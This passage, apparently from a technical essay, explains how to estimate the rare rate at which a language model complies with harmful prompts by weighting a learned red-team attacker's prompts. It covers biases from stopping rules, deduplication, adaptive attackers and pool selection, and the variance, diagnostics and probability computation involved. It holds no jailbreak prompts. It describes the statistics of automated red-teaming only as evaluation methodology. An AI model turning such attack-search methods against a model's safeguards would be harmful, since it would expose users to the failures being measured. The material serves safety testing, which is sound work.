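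### Stopping and selecting

Everything so far assumes that outcomes don't affect how many prompts the tester runs or which results count. But red-teamers often stop when they find a jailbreak, discard prompts that don't work, and remove repeats. The table shows the effect of each habit on the four-class example.

| What the tester does | Expected estimate | Compared with μ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the number of attempts and counts everything | 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ | Equal |
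| Stops at the first success | 9.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 times as high |
| Averages the weights of successful prompts only | 2.52 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 times as high |
| Counts only the two most effective classes, C and D | 2.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 per cent lower |
| Keeps one copy of each prompt | 3.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 per cent lower |

A tester who stops at the first success, on attempt T, reports that prompt's weight divided by T. An early success gives a high estimate, and the tester never makes the further attempts that would bring it down. If p is the attack success rate, 1/T averages −p ln p/(1 − p), which is 36 per cent when p is 17 per cent. The overestimate grows relative to p as success becomes rarer. With naive Monte Carlo and the same μ, stopping at the first success would overestimate μ tenfold on average.

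Testers who prefer to stop after a set number of successes r can still get an exactly unbiased estimate, as long as r is at least 2. They leave out the final success, add up the weights of the other r − 1, and divide by T − 1, where T is the total number of attempts. The last attempt is always a success under this stopping rule, so its outcome gives no information about how common successes are.

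Some stopping rules depend on outcomes less obviously. Refusals are usually shorter than full answers, so a test that stops after a fixed number of tokens runs more prompts when the model refuses more often. Discarding responses that time out also depends on outcomes, because it removes long answers more often than short refusals.

Selective reporting has the same effect on a larger scale. In the example, about 65 per cent of naive tests with 10,000 prompts would find no failures. If only the other 35 per cent were published, their estimates would average nearly three times the true rate.

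Selecting the best prompts can bias the estimate in either direction. Dropping refusals makes the estimate too high because it shrinks the denominator. Dropping an unproductive class while still dividing by all the attempts makes it too low. Here that class is B, which contributes more to μ than any other class.

Removing repeats is a less obvious mistake. The figure in the table assumes that each class is a single prompt and that the test is long enough for all four to appear. The 7 per cent error is small only by chance. If the attacker had written B 5 per cent of the time and C 80 per cent, the estimate would have been 2.7 times too high. A sample reflects Q through how often each prompt repeats, so once repeats are removed, the prompts no longer follow Q, but the weights still correct for it.

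The tester can still avoid running the model twice on the same prompt. One way is to reuse the first response for later copies, which is unbiased if every copy stays in the average. Another is to keep one copy of each prompt x and divide P(x) by the probability that x appears at least once, 1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ. The sum of these values over the distinct prompts on which the model failed is an unbiased estimate, with no further division by n.

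### An attacker that learns during the test

A learned attacker often improves during testing, so each prompt depends on the outcomes of earlier ones. Unlike the dependence on outcomes described above, this does not bias the estimate if the tester computes each prompt's weight using the attacker as it was just before writing that prompt.

Write H for the full record before draw i: the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and the attacker's current settings. Given H, the distribution Qᵢ of the next prompt is known, and the earlier proof applies to that one draw:

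E[ P(Xᵢ) Yᵢ / Qᵢ(Xᵢ) | H ] = Σ Qᵢ(x) · [P(x)/Qᵢ(x)] · f(x) = μ.

The result is μ for every possible H, so averaging over all possible records also gives μ. The average of a fixed number of draws therefore has expected value μ as well.

*Adaptive Monte Carlo Maximum Likelihood* (2014) applies this conditional-expectation argument to a different integral. It adds that the deviations from the true value are martingale differences, meaning that each averages zero given everything before it. Such deviations are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, even though the draws depend on one another. *Stochastic adaptation of importance sampler* (2007) concludes that the proposal may depend on earlier samples in almost any way, because it cancels out of each term.

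The support condition has to hold in every round, but an attacker rewarded for successes may abandon prompts that seldom work. If it gives up class B halfway through, the expected estimate is 23 per cent too low. Drawing a defensive share of prompts from P in each round prevents this. The target must also stay the same, so its developer can't patch it during the test, and it can't retain information from one prompt to the next. The tester shouldn't give more weight to rounds that appear more precise, because a round with no successes has an observed variance of zero and would appear the most precise.

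The simpler option is to freeze the attacker after training and draw fresh prompts. The final attacker depends on its training data, but given that attacker, the new prompts are ordinary draws from a known Q. The generic procedure in *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) repeatedly draws, weights and adapts, then draws once more from the last proposal. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the estimate can use the samples from every round or only from the last. Angell and colleagues use only the last round, tuning their modified model on a tenth of the queries and then generating new responses for all of them.

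Kim and colleagues train their proposal with the cross-entropy method. In each of ten rounds, they draw prompts by filling in the blanks of a template, find the ones that fail, and move each blank's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the weighted frequencies among those failures. Because the steps are small, every filler keeps at least about 35 per cent of its original probability after ten rounds, so no prompt's probability falls to zero. Their pseudocode then mixes P into the proposal and draws fresh prompts for the estimate.

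When counting costs, however, Kim and colleagues assume the training prompts can be reused. Reuse is valid if each prompt keeps the weight from the round that produced it. Weighting every prompt as though the final attacker had written it biases the estimate.

First, the early attacker samples the classes with different probabilities from the final attacker. Suppose training starts with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 for the four classes and always ends with the probabilities in the example. Weighting the first round's prompts with the final attacker's probabilities multiplies each class's expected contribution by the ratio of its starting probability to its final one. The expected estimate is then 1.99 × 10⁻⁵, less than half of μ.

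The other is that the final attacker has learned from the prompts being weighted. Suppose there are two prompts that always succeed, each with probability ½ under both P and the initial attacker, so that μ = 1. After one draw, the attacker raises the probability of the drawn prompt to 0.9. Dividing by the new probability gives an estimate of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, every time. On average, the final attacker still gives each prompt probability ½, but it always gives extra probability to the prompt that was drawn, which lowers that prompt's weight. Averaging the distributions from all the rounds doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate either, because the later distributions still depend on the earlier prompts.

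### Choosing from a fixed pool

Sometimes the tester already has a pool of N prompts, such as a sample of logged traffic, but can test only M of them. The rate to estimate is the plain average of f over all N prompts. Testing a prompt twice would waste effort, so the tester chooses without replacement, perhaps using a classifier that takes little compute to pick prompts that look likely to make the model fail.

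The difficulty is that a prompt has probability zero once the tester has chosen it. Every draw after the first therefore violates the support condition, and Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that ordinary importance weights are biased here and not even consistent. But the missing prompts are exactly the ones with known results, so the tester can add those results back. Let qₘ be the probability with which the tester chose the m-th prompt from those remaining, and Yₘ its result. The quantity

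aₘ = Yₘ/(N qₘ) + (1/N)(Y₁ + … + Yₘ₋₁)

has the right mean in every round. The weighted term accounts for the untested prompts, by the same conditional-expectation argument as for a learning attacker, and the added term accounts for the rest.

Averaging the aₘ gives an unbiased estimate, but one that puts too much weight on early draws. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by combining them with constants that depend only on m, M and N, never on the data. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

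μ̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ Yₘ, with vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1].

If the tester chooses uniformly, every vₘ is 1 and the estimate is a plain average. If M = N, every vₘ is again 1 and the estimate is the exact rate for the pool's recorded results.

A pool of four prompts illustrates the correction. One prompt always fails and the other three never do, so the rate is 0.25. The tester picks two prompts. On the first pick, the failing prompt has probability 0.7 and each of the others has probability 0.1. The tester then rescales the remaining prompts' probabilities to sum to 1 for the second pick.

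| When the failing prompt comes up | Probability | Ordinary weights | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.179 | 0.286 |
| Second | 0.233 | 0.161 | 0.214 |
| Never | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.1625 | 0.25 |

LURE still requires that every remaining prompt has some chance of selection. Always taking the prompt with the highest predicted risk violates this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the risk scores into selection probabilities, or choosing uniformly at random a small fraction of the time. If some prompts can never be selected, the estimate falls short by the sum of their failures divided by N, the same shortfall as when an attacker never writes class D prompts.

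Farquhar and colleagues devised the weights for choosing training data, where they found that removing the bias can make neural networks worse. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the same weights to evaluation, where they argue the bias is far more harmful. Picking the examples on which a model is least certain tends to overstate its error, since those examples are harder than average. The overstatement is larger for overconfident models, so it can also distort comparisons between models.

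Active testing trains a second model to predict the loss on each untested example. It samples an example with probability proportional to the predicted loss, obtains the true label, and can retrain the predictor before choosing the next example. For jailbreaks, the loss would be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a refusal. Bad predictions don't bias the estimate, because the weights use the actual sampling probabilities. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that uniform sampling is also unbiased, so active testing can only improve on it by lowering the variance. According to *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the variance is strictly lower than under uniform sampling if the predictions are exactly proportional to the true losses.

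LURE is unbiased for the failure rate in the pool it samples from. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) makes this explicit by defining its target as the average loss over a fixed pool and checking estimates against the labels of the whole pool. If the pool is itself a random sample from a wider population, LURE is also unbiased for the wider rate, but it cannot be more precise than testing the entire pool, however the prompts are chosen. Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 10 per cent therefore still requires a pool of about ten million prompts, although the model has to answer only the M prompts that the tester chooses.

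## How far off can an unbiased estimate be?

An unbiased procedure gets the failure rate right on average over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs it once. The likely distance between that one estimate and μ depends on how often the attacker succeeds and how much the weights of its successes differ.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Each attempt contributes w(X)Y to the average, and the mean of this quantity is μ. Because Y is 0 or 1, Y² = Y. The quantity's mean square is therefore Σ Q(x) w(x)² f(x), so for n independent attempts

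Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [Σ Q(x) w(x)² f(x) − μ²].

Let s be the attack success rate, and let c be the standard deviation of the weights among successful attempts, divided by their mean. That mean is μ/s, so the sum in the brackets equals s(μ/s)²(1 + c²). Dividing everything by μ² gives

Var(μ̂)/μ² = (1/n) [(1 − s)/s + c²/s].

Yang and colleagues derive the same split for weighted responses, calling the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. The quantity c² is also the chi-squared divergence between the distribution of failures under P and the distribution of failures the attacker finds. It is zero if each kind of failure makes up the same share of failures in the attacker's samples as in ordinary use.

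The attacker in the four-class example is far from that.

| Class | Weight | Share of the attacker's successes | Share of failures under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.0796 | 0.15% | 46.4% |
| C | 0.00015 | 70.5% | 42.0% |
| D | 0.0001 | 29.4% | 11.7% |

With s = 0.17, the scarcity term is 4.9. The dispersion term is 857 because c² is 146. A relative standard error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 862/0.01, or 86,000 attempts, 27 times fewer than the 2.3 million for naive Monte Carlo. Nearly all of these attempts are needed because of class B. If the weights were equal and the success rate stayed the same, fewer than 500 attempts would be enough. Raising the success rate to 100 per cent with the weights just as uneven would still require about 14,600.

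### Why most tests come out too low

Suppose the tester can make only 1,000 attempts. Class B produces a success once in 4,000 attempts, so most tests contain no Class B successes. When one does occur, it receives a very large weight.

| Class B successes in 1,000 attempts | Share of tests | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 0.54 μ |
| One | 19.5% | 2.39 μ |
| Two or more | 2.6% | 4.4 μ |

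The three rows average out to μ because the estimate is unbiased. But 78 per cent of tests give an estimate of about half the true rate, and almost no test gives one close to the true rate. The estimate can be too low in most tests and still be unbiased because it is much too high in a few.

When a test contains no class B success, the error bar doesn't show that the estimate is far too low. Such a test typically contains about 120 successes from C and 50 from D, with similar weights. The usual formula then gives a relative standard error of 7 per cent, and the tester reports about (2.3 ± 0.16) × 10⁻⁵. The true rate is 12 of these standard errors higher.

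The asymmetry holds for any unbiased estimate that is never negative. If the estimate averages μ, it can exceed 10μ in at most a tenth of tests, because otherwise those tests alone would push the average above μ. There is no such limit on how often it can be far too low, and it can be a hundred times too low in 99 per cent of tests.

This also makes it hard to compare methods experimentally. The obvious score is the squared relative error, averaged over repeated tests. An estimate that is too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, whereas an estimate of 10μ has one of 81 and an estimate of 100μ has one of 9,801. Yang and colleagues point out that the average can therefore depend on overestimates so rare that none occurs in the experiment, which makes a bad method look good. They instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95 per cent of runs.

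### The best attacker for measuring

Which proposal would make the variance as small as possible? The part of the variance that depends on Q is Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because Q sums to 1,

Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) ≥ [Σ P(x) √f(x)]²,

with equality when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give this result for testing simulated drivers and walking robots that sometimes crash or fall. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, derive it for engineering simulators whose output varies from run to run, such as models of wind turbines.

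Textbooks more often recommend sampling in proportion to P(x)f(x), which is the distribution of failing prompts under P. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the two rules are the same, since √f = f when f is 0 or 1. Every attempt then succeeds with weight μ, so a single attempt gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly because it requires knowing μ, but a learned proposal should approximate it.

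When responses are random, the best choice is to sample prompts in proportion to P(x)√f(x) rather than P(x)f(x). The tester learns little from each attempt at a prompt that fails once in a thousand tries, and the square root gives such prompts a larger share of the attempts than their share of the failures.

| Proposal | Class B | Class C | Class D | Attack success rate | Attempts for 10% error |
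|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (naive Monte Carlo) | 2.0% | 0.009% | 0.001% | 0.004% | 2,300,000 |
| The example's attacker | 25% | 60% | 10% | 17% | 86,000 |
| Proportional to P f | 46.4% | 42.0% | 11.7% | 14% | 47,000 |
| Proportional to P √f | 93.0% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 25,000 |

The best proposal succeeds about a tenth as often as the example's attacker but needs fewer than a third as many attempts. Training an attacker only to succeed would move it away from the best proposal and towards class D.

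Even the best proposal needs about 25,000 attempts here. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the responses, which no choice of prompts can remove. Chen and Choe give the minimum variance for any simulator. For failures it is {[Σ P(x)√f(x)]² − μ²}/n, which is zero only if each prompt's outcome is fixed.

Kim and colleagues say that the P(x)f(x) rule minimises variance, although the majority votes they test are random. The difference between the rules with and without the square root shrinks as they take each vote over more answers, because this pushes a prompt's failure probability towards 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues and Angell and colleagues weight responses, so the rule without the square root is correct for them as long as the judge always gives the same verdict on the same response.

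Since f is unknown, a tester has to approximate the best proposal. Chen and Choe spend part of the budget on a pilot sample, fit a regression model of how often each input fails, and draw the rest of the sample from the resulting proposal. If the regression model has the right form, the best pilot size grows as n^(2/3), so the pilot is a smaller share of a larger budget.

Uesato and colleagues learn a prediction f̂ of f from earlier versions of the system, saved during training, because those fail more often. They draw inputs from P, keep each input x with probability √f̂(x), and test only those they keep. Each failure gets a weight of Z/√f̂(x), where Z is the average of √f̂ over a large separate sample from P. A wrong prediction affects the variance but not the bias, provided f̂ stays above some positive floor. Multiplying every prediction by the same constant has no effect. Uesato and colleagues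 also let the tester replace the square root with another power, larger if the predictions run too high and smaller if they run too low.

In the four-class example, this procedure would keep one prompt in about 1,480, even with perfect predictions. The 25,000 tests would require screening 37 million prompts, which saves effort over naive Monte Carlo only if a prediction takes less than about a sixteenth as much work as a test. The procedure also depends on the earlier versions failing in the same sorts of ways as the final system. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if the final system's failures look nothing like those the predictor learned from.

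### How many attempts are enough?

The variance is not the only guide to sample size, and it can be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log w(x).

They prove that roughly e^D samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where D is the divergence of P from Q, as long as log w(x) doesn't vary much when x comes from P.

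This version of the result is about absolute error, which is not very informative when failures are rare. If Q = P, the divergence is 0 and e^D is 1, which suggests that one sample is enough. One sample will nearly always give an estimate of zero, which is within 0.00005 of the true rate only because the true rate is so small.

For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace P with P_fail, the distribution of prompts that have just failed in ordinary use, so that P_fail(x) = P(x)f(x)/μ. The divergence becomes

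D_fail = Σ P_fail(x) log[w(x)/μ],

and the sample size needed for a small *relative* error is about e^(D_fail). With Q = P this is 1/μ, or 23,000 in the example, which matches the cost of counting. They also prove that if n is well below this threshold, the estimate will very probably fall short of μ. So the tendency to come out too low isn't peculiar to the four classes.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove an identity that splits this divergence much as the variance splits:

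D_fail = log(1/s) + D(P_fail‖Q_fail),

where Q_fail is the distribution of the attacker's successful prompts. The required sample size is therefore 1/s, the number of attempts per success, multiplied by a factor for how badly the attacker's successes represent ordinary failures. Since that factor is at least 1, an attacker with a low divergence must succeed often. But an attacker that succeeds often may still have a high divergence, and Beh and colleagues show that the number of observed failures can grow without limit while the estimate fails to converge.

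For the four classes, D_fail is 4.1 and e^(D_fail) is 61, the product of 5.9 attempts per success and a mismatch factor of 10.4. But 61 attempts are too few, because only 1.5 per cent of such tests would include a class B success. The threshold is reliable only when log[w(x)/μ] stays close to its average. Here it is 7.5 for class B and about 1 for classes C and D, so none of them is close to the average.

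Beh and colleagues replace the threshold with an exact condition. The estimate converges to μ in relative terms if and only if w(x)/(μn) goes to zero for failures drawn from P_fail. In practice, n must be much larger than w(x)/μ for nearly all the failures that occur in ordinary use. In class B, which accounts for 46 per cent of failures, w(x)/μ is 1,855, so a thousand attempts is too few, while 86,000 is about 46 times the ratio.

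The variance sometimes calls for more samples than this because very rare, very large weights inflate it, even when most tests would never include one. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to describe a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 samples by the divergence (though the threshold is blurred by a factor of about 50 either way) and 2.8 million by the variance. Beh and colleagues analyse a standard Gaussian test problem in which the estimate from a well-chosen proposal converges however slowly n grows, although its variance is infinite. They conjecture that naive Monte Carlo may still converge faster once n is large enough for both methods to work.

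### Weights over a whole prompt

The weight of a prompt, like that of a run of coin tosses, is a product, with one ratio per token:

w(x) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)/Q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), over t = 1 to T.

Small differences between the two models at each token add up in log w(x), so they multiply in w(x). If the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q averages 0.1 per token, then D(P‖Q) is 0.1T for a prompt of T tokens. The threshold e^D is about 7 for a 20-token prompt, about 22,000 for 100 tokens and nearly 500 million for 200.

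The same happens to the unevenness of weights among failures. If the ratios at different tokens are independent and each has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its mean, then 1 + c² equals 1.09ᵀ for a prompt of T tokens. For a 10 per cent error, an attacker with a success rate of 17 per cent would need about 3,200 attempts with 20-token prompts, 44,000 with 50 tokens, and 3.2 million with 100. Real ratios aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a method that works on short templates may fail on long conversations.

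Tiny weights alone don't make the estimate imprecise. If every failing prompt had a weight of 10⁻³⁰, c would be zero, and the estimate would be as precise as the success rate allowed. The attacker therefore has to make every kind of failing prompt more likely by a similar factor. Yang and colleagues warn that training works against this, because strengthening the failures a proposal already finds makes the others harder to discover.

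Tilting only part of the text is one way to stop the ratios accumulating. Angell and colleagues generate the first few tokens of a response with a modified model and then switch to the original model. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the weight. For prompts, the attacker would write the opening and a model of ordinary users would finish it, which would leave the attacker less control over how the prompt ends.

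### What a defensive mixture costs

The defensive mixture described earlier, Q_λ = (1 − λ)Q + λP, caps every weight at 1/λ. Its effect on the variance has two simple bounds.

Because Q_λ(x) is at least λP(x), the relative variance is at most 1/(λμ) per attempt, so the estimate from n attempts is never much worse than naive Monte Carlo with λn prompts. Because Q_λ(x) is also at least (1 − λ)Q(x), the mixture needs at most about 1/(1 − λ) times as many attempts as the attacker alone. With λ = 0.1, the mixture needs at most about 11 per cent more attempts than the attacker alone, and at most about ten times as many as naive Monte Carlo.

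In the example, the number of attempts rises from 86,000 to 95,000, with almost no benefit to the tester. The cap of 10 is far above the weight of any failing class, and it noticeably reduces only the weight of class A, which never fails.

A defensive mixture limits the damage when the attacker neglects an important class, but the estimate can still need more attempts than naive Monte Carlo. Suppose training has reduced class B to one in a million of the attacker's prompts, with class A making up the difference. A success from B now has a weight of 19,900, and reducing the error to 10 per cent takes 22 billion attempts, about 9,000 times as many as naive Monte Carlo needs. With a defensive share of 10 per cent, the weight falls to just under 10 and the number of attempts to 11 million, which is still nearly five times as many as naive Monte Carlo needs.

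### What the diagnostics detect

Testers have several ways to check whether the weights are too uneven. The best known is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of draws when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. Testers can compute it over all attempts or over the successes alone, and Yang and colleagues do both.

In the example, the effective sample size over all 1,000 attempts is about 52. This number almost entirely reflects the 50 or so prompts from class A, which have the largest weights and never fail. Calculating it over only the successes gives a more relevant figure.

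Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another diagnostic, the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. They offer 1 per cent as a possible threshold for calling n large enough. The table shows this share and the other checks for the successes from a single test, assuming typical numbers of successes from C and D.

| In a test of 1,000 attempts | No class B success | One class B success |
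|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.54 μ | 2.39 μ |
| Reported relative standard error | 7% | 78% |
| Effective sample size of the successes | 165 out of 170 | 1.7 out of 171 |
| Largest share of the total weight | 0.7% | 78% |

Every check passes in the column where the tester has missed nearly half the failure rate, and every check fails in the column where the tester has found the missing class. A passed check may therefore only mean that the tester hasn't yet sampled the prompts that matter. But a failed check is evidence of a problem, so the tester should collect more data instead of deleting the outlier.

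Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this for the standard error. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. The same size works for every problem, no matter how far apart P and Q are. The size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem is an objection in principle. But in their coin example, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small over a million samples and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

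They also construct a case in which their own diagnostic fails. Q is uniform over N points, and P puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the sample includes the heavy point, every weight is ½, so none stands out, and the estimated total is half the true value.

In that case, averaging the weights would reveal the error, because the average should be 1. The check is much weaker for rare failures, as in the example where class D was omitted. Even if B, C and D were all missing, the average would fall by only 0.02, which is much smaller than its standard error of 0.13 over 1,000 attempts.

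The statistician Aki Vehtari and colleagues developed Pareto tail fits, which fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The distribution's shape parameter, k, describes how quickly those weights thin out. If k is above 0.5, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, and values above about 0.7 are a warning that the estimate is unreliable. This method can detect a heavy tail before the most extreme weights turn up, which the effective sample size can't do. But it extrapolates from the weights in the sample, so it works only if the missing weights continue the same pattern. In a test without a class B success, the largest weights among the successes are all exactly 0.00015, so the fit can't reveal that a weight 500 times larger is possible.

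A tester could also train two attackers independently and compare their estimates. If the estimates differ by much more than their error bars, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, since attackers trained on the same reward may learn to undersample the same prompts. Even if both attackers sampled from the example's distribution and made 1,000 attempts each, in 61 per cent of paired tests neither would have a class B success, and both estimates would be close to half the true rate.

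The second attacker is more useful for checking individual prompts. For each prompt that succeeds, the tester can compute the weight it would have had under the first attacker. A very large weight means that the first attacker generates that prompt far less often than it occurs in the target distribution.

Comparison with naive Monte Carlo is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the attacker. Angell and colleagues compare weighted estimates from 1,000 responses per query with plain counts from 10,000, and the two agree for most queries. The comparison can expose wrong weights or a badly chosen proposal, but only where failures are common enough to appear in the plain sample. If 10,000 responses contain no failure, the count is consistent with any rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A tester can compare the two methods on a weaker model or a more dangerous population of prompts, but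 must then assume that the attacker covers the rarer failures of the real target equally well.

Naive samples are also useful because they contain failures in their true proportions. In the example, 100,000 ordinary prompts would produce only about four failures, too few for a precise rate. But about two of those would come from class B, and there is an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one class B failure. A tester who then found that the attacker hardly ever wrote class B prompts would know which prompts to investigate.

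### Failures that no attempt has reached

None of these checks can show whether a model fails on prompts that the sample missed. Suppose two models behave identically except on a set of prompts S, where one always refuses and the other always complies. If each attempt has probability q of falling in S, all n attempts miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The tester then has the same prompts, weights and verdicts for both models, so any diagnostic computed from those data has the same value for both, even though their failure rates differ by P(S).

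An unbiased estimate can be far too low. Suppose a set of prompts, S, makes up one in a thousand ordinary prompts but only one in a million of the attacker's. A test of 86,000 attempts then has a 92 per cent chance of missing S. If the model always fails on S, a tester who misses it will report less than a twentieth of the true failure rate.

Ruling this out requires a limit on the weights of unsampled prompts. The observed weights can't provide this limit because, as Yang and colleagues warn, the measured effective sample size can stay high no matter how large the true dispersion of the weights is.

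A defensive mixture does provide such a limit, because it fixes the cap in advance. If some kind of failure contributes u to the failure rate, each attempt finds it with probability at least λu. If n attempts include no failure of that kind, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that u is below about 3/(λn). With λ = 0.1 and 86,000 attempts, this limit is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the whole failure rate in the example. Lowering the limit to μ would take about 700,000 attempts, 70,000 of them drawn from P.

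## Can a learned attacker's prompt probabilities be computed?

The weight P(x)/Q(x) is useful only if the tester can calculate both probabilities, and attack tools rarely report either. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming finds failures without showing how probable they are. The tester can use the weights to estimate that probability, but how easily depends on how the attacker generates its prompts.

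### The easy case

An open-weight attacker is a language model whose parameters the tester can download. If it writes each prompt from left to right and does nothing else, Q(x) is exact. At each step the model gives every token v a score ℓ(v). With temperature τ, and with truncation that keeps only the tokens in a set K, it chooses v with probability

exp(ℓ(v)/τ) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)/τ), summed over the tokens u in K.

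The log-probability of a prompt x is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, including the token that ends the text. Without the end token, the sum is the log-probability that a prompt *begins* with x. The tester should subtract log Q(x) from log P(x) before exponentiating, because the probability of a long prompt can be too small for a computer to store.

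The tester should also save the log-probabilities while the attacker is writing, because other software may give different values later, even with the same parameters. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the differences to how each program implements the same operations and to the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which can change with the batch size. In a training run with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the log-probabilities differed little per token on average, but the largest differences were close to 1.0. A difference of that size on one token changes a prompt's weight by a factor of about 2.7.

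*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only small differences in a conventional model but some very large ones in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. A rounding error can change which sub-networks the model uses. If the scoring software gives a token probability p, and its log-odds exceed the sampling software's by ε, the scoring probability divided by the sampling probability is p + (1 − p)e^ε. With ε = 1, this ratio is 2.7 for a token with a probability of 1 per cent, but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 99 per cent. The mismatch therefore affects prompts with many improbable tokens the most.

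The remedy is to use the probabilities from the sampling software, as Yu and colleagues and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) require. These remain correct even if rounding varies between batches, because each weight uses the distribution that produced that draw. For the same reason, an attacker may learn during the test. The tester still has to check whether the software reports probabilities before or after temperature and truncation are applied.

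### Hidden paths

Many attackers take intermediate steps besides writing the prompt from left to right. These steps form a hidden path z, and different paths can lead to the same prompt.

| What the attacker does | What the path z contains |
|---|---|
| Reasons before writing the prompt | The reasoning text |
| Revises the prompt against the target | Earlier drafts and the target's replies |
| Filters its drafts | The rejected drafts |
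| Writes tokens that the target receives as text | The particular token string |

The software may provide Q(x, z), the probability of taking path z and ending with prompt x. The weight needs the total over all paths:

Q(x) = Σ Q(x, z), summed over every z that leads to x.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-token reasoning texts, so the tester can't add them up.

Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2022), in *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables*, show how to avoid the sum. The tester chooses a distribution r(z|x), which can be any guess at which path led to x, and gives each draw the extended weight

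w(x, z) = P(x) r(z|x) / Q(x, z).

The expected value of one attempt is then

Σ Q(x, z) · [P(x) r(z|x)/Q(x, z)] · f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) · [Σ r(z|x)] = μ.

The first sum runs over prompts and paths. The last step requires only that r(z|x) add up to 1 over the paths for each prompt, so r doesn't have to resemble the attacker's real behaviour. However, for each prompt x that can fail under P, r must give no probability to paths that the attacker cannot take to x, because any probability it gives them is lost from the estimate. r may give zero probability to paths that the attacker does take, and draws along those paths then get a weight of zero.

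The best choice is r(z|x) = Q(z|x), the true distribution of paths given the prompt, which makes the extended weight equal to P(x)/Q(x) on every path. Any other choice leaves the average weight for each prompt unchanged but multiplies its mean square by

Σ r(z|x)²/Q(z|x), summed over z,

which is always greater than 1. A poor r therefore costs variance and not bias. The cost can still be large enough to make the test useless.

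### Why estimating Q(x) is different

Dividing by an estimate of Q(x), even an unbiased one, makes the weight too large on average. Because 1/t is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of 1/Q̂(x) is at least 1/Q(x), with equality only if the estimate never varies. For instance, if Q̂(x) is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 times Q(x), then 1/Q̂(x) is either 2 or 0.67 times 1/Q(x), which averages to 1.33 times.

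In a two-path example, the attacker chooses plan A or plan B with equal probability, then writes a certain prompt x with probability 0.16 under plan A and 0.04 under plan B. So Q(x, A) = 0.08, Q(x, B) = 0.02 and Q(x) = 0.10. If P(x) = 0.001, the correct weight is P(x)/Q(x) = 0.01. Among the draws that produce x, 80 per cent come from plan A and 20 per cent from plan B.

| Method | Weight with A | Weight with B | Chance of A | Average weight |
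|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended, r = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.01 |
| Extended, r = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 80% | 0.01 |
| Extended, r = (0.1, 0.9) | 0.00125 | 0.045 | 80% | 0.01 |
| Estimated Q(x), one fresh plan | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 50% | 0.0156 |

In the last row, the tester picks a new plan at random and uses the probability of x under that plan, 0.16 or 0.04, to estimate Q(x). The estimate averages 0.10, the correct value, but the weight is 56 per cent too high on average. The extended weight in the second row takes the same two values but has no bias, because it uses the plan that produced the prompt, which is more often A.

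Averaging over ten fresh plans reduces the bias to about 4 per cent. Testing more prompts doesn't reduce it, because every weight for x has the same upward bias.

The tester can correct this exactly by including the real plan in the average. Averaging the probability of x under the real plan and one fresh plan gives 0.16 in 40 per cent of cases, 0.10 in 50 per cent and 0.04 in 10 per cent. The reciprocals of these results average exactly 10, which is 1/Q(x). The same holds for any number of fresh plans, and using more lowers the variance. Lew and colleagues give a more general method, in which r may itself be a sampling program with hidden steps and a further guess to account for them.

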